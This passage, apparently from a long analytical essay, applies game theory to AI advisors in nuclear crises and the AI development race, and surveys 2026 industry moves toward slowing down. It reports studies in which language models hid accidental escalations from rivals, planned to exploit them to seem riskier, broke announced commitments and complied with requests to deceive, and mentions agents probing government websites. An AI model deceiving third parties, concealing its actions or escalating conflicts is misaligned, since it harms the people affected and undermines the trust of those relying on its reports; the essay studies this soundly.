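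Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, about 7% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

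The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Territory moved according to the gap between the two players' actions, so conceding lost more ground than standing still and earned nothing in return. A model with the goal of avoiding war therefore had little reason to concede.

The models were no more open about accidents. At nuclear levels, the program running the games sometimes raised a model's action by one to three steps and told only that model. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the rival, but none explicitly said that an escalation had been unintended. Gemini planned to use one of its accidents to seem more willing to take risks than it was, and GPT-5.2 saw a similar opportunity. The program imposed these escalations at random, though Jacobs reports them as cases in which the models went beyond their own reasoning.

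### How bad was a crash in these games?

Payne did not give the models a value for L, or any explicit goal beyond the rules for winning. But the scenarios described what would happen if they yielded. In one, backing down would lead one ally after another to defect. In another, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

If yielding is at least as bad as war, L is 1 or less, and holding firm is the right move whatever the rival does. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, when Gemini did so by turn 4 of the scenario about an imminent attack. That choice is alarming if a real government's intelligence could be wrong, but it followed the briefing's recommendation. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would play if they believed that a crash was ten or a hundred times as bad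 as yielding.

The experiment provides even less evidence about two governments that consult the same model, because each model met its own copy only once. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. But the Claude game was about a rising power and the GPT-5.2 game was about alliances, so the different scenarios may account for some of the difference in results.

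Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have. Both sides also moved at the same time, which suits chicken but not a crisis in which one government can see the other's ships turn back before it decides.

### Plain games of chicken

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played 38 games, including chicken and a higher-stakes version of it, under neutral labels and with no story about nuclear war. On an index of risk-taking, 20 of the 25 scored below 0.09. Affonso thinks this fits training that penalises extreme outputs.

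The index only loosely measures how often a model holds firm, because it seems to combine the two chicken games with two others about signalling and cheap talk. The newest models also played only against preset opponents, such as one that always makes the same move, and only once against each. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models are naturally hawkish.

Models from the same family can also behave very differently. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten smaller open-weight models play single rounds of chicken, 300 per pairing. One of IBM's Granite models held firm in 96% of rounds, while a smaller and a larger version never did.

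On a scale from 0 to 100, the two versions that always yielded scored about 87, the best in the group, and the one that nearly always held firm scored about 70, the worst. These Granite scores are about what the running payoffs would produce if rivals held firm 30% of the time, which is three times the critical risk. With L = 10, and the payoffs rescaled so that a crash is 0 and a win is 100, a player who always yields would score 88 against such rivals, and a player who always holds firm would score 70. Yielding scores well there because many other players are reckless.

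A model's announcements may not help a rival predict it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often agents broke commitments they had announced, in groups of copies of one model. In the volunteer's dilemma, a close relative of chicken, a GPT model broke 29% of its commitments, a Claude model 62% and a Llama model 66%. In the diner's dilemma, the GPT model broke 97% and the Claude model 27%. The GPT and Claude models' behavior in one game would have been a poor guide to whether a rival could trust them in the other.

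Experience with an old version of a model may not help predict the new one either. Affonso found that the rate at which OpenAI's small models cooperated fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive versions, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Those figures come from games about cooperation, not chicken. But if firmness changes in the same way, a rival that can predict an AI advisor this year may mispredict it once the model is updated.

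Researchers do not yet know why models escalate in some settings and hold back in others. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They conclude that we don't know where the escalation comes from and should find out.

### Models as advisors

Worry about AI advisors in wartime began with two experiments from 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first, in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight simulated countries through a 14-day crisis, and all five models were prone to sudden escalation. In the second, Payne reports, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both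 experiments are now several generations old.

In most of these experiments, the model plays a leader rather than an advisor. An honest advisor has to judge moves by its principal's payoffs, whatever it would do itself. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closer to testing advice. In it, nine models each served as strategic advisor to a country and chose its last move after nine scripted rounds of escalation.

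Only the advisor's side had nuclear weapons, so the game was not chicken. Under the rules, launching them was always the best move. The experiment varied only the language of the prompt, and the paper's full title recommends Japanese to anyone who doesn't want the model to advise a strike. The principal's payoffs are the same in every language, so an advisor whose answer changes with the language is not following them.

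A model might also misstate how cautious its principal is. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even when it recognised that rivals were taking its restraint for weakness. An advisor with that habit might tell a principal with L = 10 to yield when the chance of a firm rival was only 5%. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs, suggests that AI models may not understand "stakes" as humans perceive them. If so, they could overestimate or underestimate L.

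In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) are more concerned about the person receiving the advice. They argue that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation.

None of the experiments above put a person in a crisis and measured how the advice affected that person's choices. In a fairly simple, direct test of honesty, the experimenter would tell the model its principal's L, vary the chance that the rival holds firm, and check whether the model switches from recommending firmness to recommending yielding when that chance reaches 1/L. In a second test, the experimenter could let the rival question the model and record what the model reveals.

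### May an AI negotiator bluff?

Many models will deceive others if their user asks them to. Affonso cites experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to be dishonest, while human agents complied with 42%. Whether an AI negotiator would help a cautious player pretend to be resolute therefore depends largely on the rules its developer trained it to follow.

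Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such rules, Anthropic in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. The January 2026 version of the constitution lists not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf as one of the standards of a good professional.

Suppose a government with L = 10 uses a negotiator that may not deceive third parties. The rule has different effects on different tactics:

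- The negotiator may not tell the rival that its government would rather fight than give way, because that is false.
- It may decline to discuss the government's resolve at all. But it has to decline for reckless governments as well, or the refusal itself will reveal caution.
- It may announce a commitment that the government has really made, such as standing orders it cannot withdraw in time.
- It may warn that the crisis could get out of hand, if that is true. A player with L = 10 can honestly run a 5% risk of a crash to make a firm rival yield.

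A model deceives nobody by telling the foreign minister in private that a bluff would probably work. Drafting the bluff for the minister to deliver is a harder case, because the model makes no false statement to the rival itself but helps the minister deceive it. A rule that covers only the model's own statements would allow the draft, while a rule worded like the one in Anthropic's constitution would seem to forbid it.

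The ban on bluffing may do a cautious government little harm. In the earlier example where backing down carried an extra penalty of 1, cautious players had an expected payoff of −1 whether they bluffed or not. The rival's trust in the negotiator could do more harm. If the rival knows that the model never lies, a reckless government can have the model say that it is reckless, and the rival will believe it. The claim is then no longer cheap talk, and a government whose negotiator doesn't make it looks cautious. Looking cautious hurts that government if the rival's own type stays hidden.

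This assumes that the model knows its principal's true payoffs. A cautious government could tell its own negotiator that it would rather fight than yield, and the negotiator would repeat this in good faith. A rival who suspected this would discount the claim. The government would also get worse advice, because a model with the wrong value of L would advise it to hold firm when it should yield.

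## Would honest AI advisors make AI competitors yield or feign resolve?

AI competition is a game of chicken only if each side would rather let its rival lead than have both race unsafely. Most published models of the race assume otherwise, and the difference changes what an honest advisor should recommend.

### Is AI competition a game of chicken?

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking that economies and armies need. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.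 If either accelerates, both lose c because of the risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the loss is larger, there are two equilibria, one in which both keep to the baseline and one in which both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of the stag hunt.

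Suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and x is 20%, so the gain from accelerating is 3. The first two columns below follow the RAND model, and the third changes one of its assumptions. The entries are one country's payoffs relative to the case where both go slowly.

| | Any racing costs both sides 1 | Any racing costs both sides 4 | One racer costs both sides 1, two cost them 6 |
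|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country races, rival goes slowly | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Country goes slowly, rival races | −4 | −7 | −4 |
| Both race | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

The RAND model rules out chicken because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If its rival is racing, a country that slows down lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. The game is chicken only if the gain from racing is larger than the danger from one racer but smaller than the extra danger that a second racer adds. In the third column, the gain is 3, the first racer adds a danger of 1, and the second adds 5.

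Which game two rivals are in therefore depends on what they believe about risk:

- if racing adds little danger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma;
- if even one racer is very dangerous, they are in a stag hunt;
- if one racer is tolerable but two are much worse, they are playing chicken;
- if each thinks that losing is worse than the disaster, both are reckless and both race.

The third belief is plausible if a developer with a comfortable lead would give up some of it for safety, while two close rivals would both cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states racing to deploy risky technologies, finds something similar when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The laggard then yields, in effect, by not using the risky technology unless it catches up.

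*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the fourth belief seriously, and suggests that some actors might risk everyone's death rather than lose. It adds that people who try to act responsibly will still disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious actor may decide the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many programmes, one reckless developer may be enough to cause the disaster, even if all the others yield.

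Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), agree that the usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, but reject that assumption. They argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes a rival more likely to race. This is the opposite of chicken, where a rival who sees you race has a reason to slow down. The disagreement is about how a rival would respond, which the payoff tables cannot settle.

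*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a second RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse, but adding existential risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation. Both RAND papers therefore allow for restraint if governments come to believe that the danger is large.

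Sabotage can also make the race more like chicken. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Each side would be betting that the other backs down before the sabotage leads to war. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons.

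### How close AGI is

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Each country can deter the other from defecting, which here means racing, by threatening to race forever in response. Suppose slow development earns each country 1 a round, racing alone earns 1.5, and racing together earns 0.5 each, with the AGI payoffs from the first column of the table. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country's expected payoff is 9 from cooperating and 4.7 from defecting. If the chance is 50%, the expected payoffs are 1 and 1.5.

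So the same two countries may easily keep to a slow pace while AGI is far off but be unable to when it is near, even if they are just as afraid as before. An advisor that tells its principal AGI is close may end the cooperation, even if it is right.

### What race models say about information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask whether a race becomes safer when the teams know more about each other. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between them.

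The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A larger µ means skill matters more than taking risks.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

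Disaster is least likely when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is just behind cuts corners to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, disaster requires a weak winner, so it can happen only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, disaster can happen whenever they are close, even if both teams are strong.

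The paper assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In less decisive races, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. In their main example, dropping all precautions adds 1 to a state's score, and public and private capabilities are equally risky when a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. In more decisive races than that, secrecy is safer.

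They also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. If capabilities are unknown, enmity is 1 and both sides' care matters equally, each side takes only half as much care as it would if only the winner's care mattered. A player that yields may therefore still be in danger, unless yielding means that it stops building dangerous systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate secrecy. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race. American planners already believed they were behind, but they did not know by how much, and they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev was bluffing about strength rather than resolve, but his failure suggests that a bluff may not make a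 competitor slow down.

Both papers study what teams know about capability. In both, all the teams fear a disaster equally and know this, so the models cannot show what happens when a rival learns that one team fears it more. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the reckless player of chicken, a team with enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how, during the Manhattan Project to build the American atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay until scientists had checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very improbable, and the test went ahead. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would not succeed in building one. Accurate advice about Germany's prospects might therefore have changed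 more than accurate advice about the risk of ignition did.

### Four cases of honest advice

The numbers in this part are inferred from the models in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on real developers. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are playing chicken with the running payoffs. Each has a 15% chance of being truly reckless and a 25% chance of being mistaken, meaning its L is really 10 but it acts as if L were below 1. Otherwise its L is 10 and it knows this.

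Without advice, each developer holds firm 40% of the time, so the chance of a crash is 16%. Developers that know they are cautious yield, because the 40% chance that their rival holds firm is well above their critical risk of 10%. An honest advisor corrects a developer's mistake about whether it is reckless, so an advised developer holds firm only if it is truly reckless. In the table, a rival that hears the advice also learns the advised developer's true L.

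| Who receives honest advice | Who yields | Chance of a crash | Payoff of an A with L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, in private | A unless truly reckless; B if it knows it is cautious | 6% | −0.4 |
| Only A, and B hears it | A unless truly reckless; B only if A is truly reckless and B knows it is cautious | 6% | −1 |
| Both, in private | Each unless truly reckless | 2.25% | −0.15 |
| Both, and each hears the other's | A cautious player facing a reckless one; if both are cautious, nothing settles who | 2.25% to 3% | +0.7 if cautious Bs yield to it, −1 if it yields, −0.24 if both randomise |

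Suppose only A gets honest advice, and gets it in private. An A that was mistaken about its L had been averaging −3.4, because it held firm against a rival that was firm 40% of the time. Once corrected, it yields and gets −0.4. A cautious A that already knew its L does as well as before. A therefore has no reason to mute the advisor, and strong reason to keep the advice to itself.

Suppose only A has an advisor, and B hears the advice. The crash risk is the same, but every B now holds firm against a cautious A. An A that already knew it was cautious loses 0.6 and would rather not have asked, or have asked a bolder advisor. An A that was mistaken about its caution still gains, because it gets −1 instead of −3.4. Honest advice keeps it out of a bad gamble, and disclosure removes only part of that benefit.

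Visibly committing to race would not help A here. B has had no advice and holds firm 40% of the time, so committing would have an expected payoff of −3.4. An honest advisor would recommend yielding and keeping the next conversation private. It might recommend a bluff that A could abandon, but only with evidence that B often yields to bluffs.

Crashes are least likely when both players consult honest advisors in private. Cautious players yield because they still face a 15% chance of a reckless rival. If only 5% of players were truly reckless, each cautious player would be tempted to hold firm, betting that the other's advisor had advised caution. In the mixed equilibrium, enough cautious players would do so to bring the total share holding firm to 10%, and the crash risk would be 1%. If neither player knew that the other had an advisor, the risk would be 0.25%.

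The temptation to look reckless is strongest when both players have honest advisors and each hears the other's advisor. A rival with an honest advisor fails to yield only 15% of the time, so a visible and irrevocable commitment to hold firm is worth −0.65 to A, compared with −1 if A expects to be the one who yields. B can make the same calculation, and if both commit, they crash. Two cautious players would do better to decide who yields by a public coin toss.

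In all four cases, honest advice makes a crash less likely, and it harms a cautious player only through what the rival learns. But frightening a rival is safer the better advised the rival is, which is a reason to expect some developers to want honest advisors for their competitors and bold ones for themselves.

AI developers may struggle to keep advice private. They sell access to their models, so a rival can consult the same advisor. The developer's own staff may also give the same advice publicly, which could make rivals firmer, as the pacifist's announcement did to the other side.

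Two other results suggest caution about these numbers. In Sorokin and Winter's brinkmanship contest, information about the stakes usually made peace more likely, but not always when only one side received it. Payne's simulations suggest that a model may have habits of restraint or escalation that distort its advice, so an advisor may not be honest even if it is meant to be.

### If the game is a stag hunt

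In the stag hunt above, a country should go slowly as long as the chance that its rival will race is below 25%. If the rival learns that country A fears the disaster, it becomes more confident that A will go slowly, and so more willing to go slowly itself. Revealing this fear loses a cautious player the prize in chicken, but in the stag hunt it can bring both sides to the better equilibrium. Feigning recklessness pushes both sides toward racing.

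In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races no matter what it learns. Honest advice changes the outcome only if it raises both sides' estimate of c above the gain from racing (3 in the example), which turns the game into a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues add that the two sides would also need ways to check on each other, because in all their games a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

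An honest advisor that doesn't know whether its principal is playing chicken or a stag hunt should be reluctant to recommend a show of recklessness. Appearing reckless might win the prize in chicken, but it could start the race in a stag hunt.

### Showing restraint instead of resolve

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) start from a different fear, that if the United States seemed about to gain overwhelming power from AI, its adversaries might attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using such power to threaten another country's survival. They propose that the United States convince its adversaries that it would not trample them even if it could.

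This could be worth more than toughness because L measures how bad disaster is relative to yielding, so it falls when yielding becomes more dangerous. Suppose, using the running payoffs, that a disaster would cost a country 100, falling behind peacefully would cost 10, and being trampled by the victorious rival would cost 200. If the country thinks the rival has a 10% chance of trampling it, yielding costs 29 on average and L is about 3.4. At 50%, yielding costs 105, which is more than the disaster, and L is below 1. A leader who seems ruthless may therefore turn a cautious rival into a reckless one, whereas seeming trustworthy makes it easier for the rival to yield.

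Patell and Guest consider several ways to make such a promise believable. A state ties its hands when it makes breaking its word more damaging to itself, for instance by promising in public. Political scientists usually apply this to threats, where a leader suffers for backing down, but here the leader would suffer for trampling.

One difficulty is the "power shift problem." Penalties that matter today may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and strong. Suppose trampling a rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive government, and the penalty for breaking a promise not to do so would be 10. The government would make the promise, wait until it had the power, and break it. Only a penalty above 50 would distinguish it from a restrained government, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy.

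Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. Aggressive governments gain more than restrained ones from avoiding an attack while they are still vulnerable, so they will pay at least as much to look peaceful. The military parade had the same problem, because a cautious player gained more than a reckless one from looking reckless and so had more reason to pay for it.

The second difficulty is the type shift problem. A government's intentions can change when new leaders take over or when power changes the current ones. A rival may accept that the present government is sincere and still fear the next one.

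Patell and Guest suggest layering several measures:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave;
- strengthening Congress's control over first strikes and covert action;
- keeping AI chips in another country's territory, where the United States could use them remotely but would lose them if it attacked;
- building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression.

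They concede that each measure has problems. Users can often make models do what their developers forbade, and a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might take back its chips by force. Some measures could also backfire by suggesting that new weapons are on the way. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to the more drastic ones now.

The rival may not need complete reassurance, though. It may doubt that overwhelming power from AI is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample anybody. Suppose the rival puts the chances of these three things at 60%, 70% and 60%, which gives a 25% chance of being trampled. Suppose also that it would attack if that chance were above 20%. Measures that reduce only the last of the three figures, to 40%, lower the overall chance to 17%, which is enough to prevent the attack.

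Patell and Guest answer the complaint that restraint is a concession to adversaries by pointing out that the United States would itself avoid a war. An honest advisor could recommend restraint for that reason alone. Unlike feigned resolve, sincere restraint requires no deception, but a government that doesn't intend to show restraint has a strong incentive to ask its advisor to help it pretend.

### What AI companies did in 2026

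In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In chicken, if a company promises unconditionally to pause, its rivals know they can safely press on, so it makes sense to withdraw the promise. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt also has reason not to slow down alone, so the decision fits all three games.

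By the summer, the AI race already seemed to be slowing. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared August to a motor race slowed by a safety car, although the companies had no formal agreement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours.

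Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump was sceptical. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

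If the companies were playing chicken, Amodei's open fear should have encouraged his rivals to press ahead. Their public answers were closer to those expected in a stag hunt, but agreeing in public did not commit them to anything. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that companies can signal good intentions without changing what they do, while signals that require sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. A call for everybody to slow down, like any appeal for peace, is also weak evidence of the caller's intentions.

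On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and delayed the first major stage of training Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. Smaller-scale research continued, which would recover some of the lost time. He also asked Congress to require risk assessments and audits, and to limit how fast companies can use new models to build the next ones.

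Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered within hours with a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article also reports OpenAI's warning that, without shared rules, careful companies would lose to rivals that ignore the risks. A player in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt who wants assurance about the others would make the same complaint. OpenAI did not explain what the government should do or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

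*AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report, states that by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company giving way, but its stated reason was the state of its own safeguards, and it does not seem to have given way to a rival. OpenAI had paused training of its latest models in September, and the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. A company that slows down because it fears its own system has concluded that racing is too dangerous even if nobody else races, as in the second column of the first table, so it is not yielding in a game of chicken.

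The companies may also have less flattering motives. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16% on the day of the essay, though a broker also published a favourable report and the company was added to a stock index that day. Each new model costs more than the last, so a slower race may please investors. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. On that view, the companies have exaggerated their fear, the reverse of feigning resolve. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law might treat it as a cartel.

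These explanations are compatible, and executives who sincerely fear a disaster may also notice that a slower race would benefit them. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security by January. If Anthropic waits longer and its rivals use the time to get ahead, that would be evidence against the race being a stag hunt. If the rivals also slow down without a law requiring it, it would be harder to argue that the race is a game of chicken.
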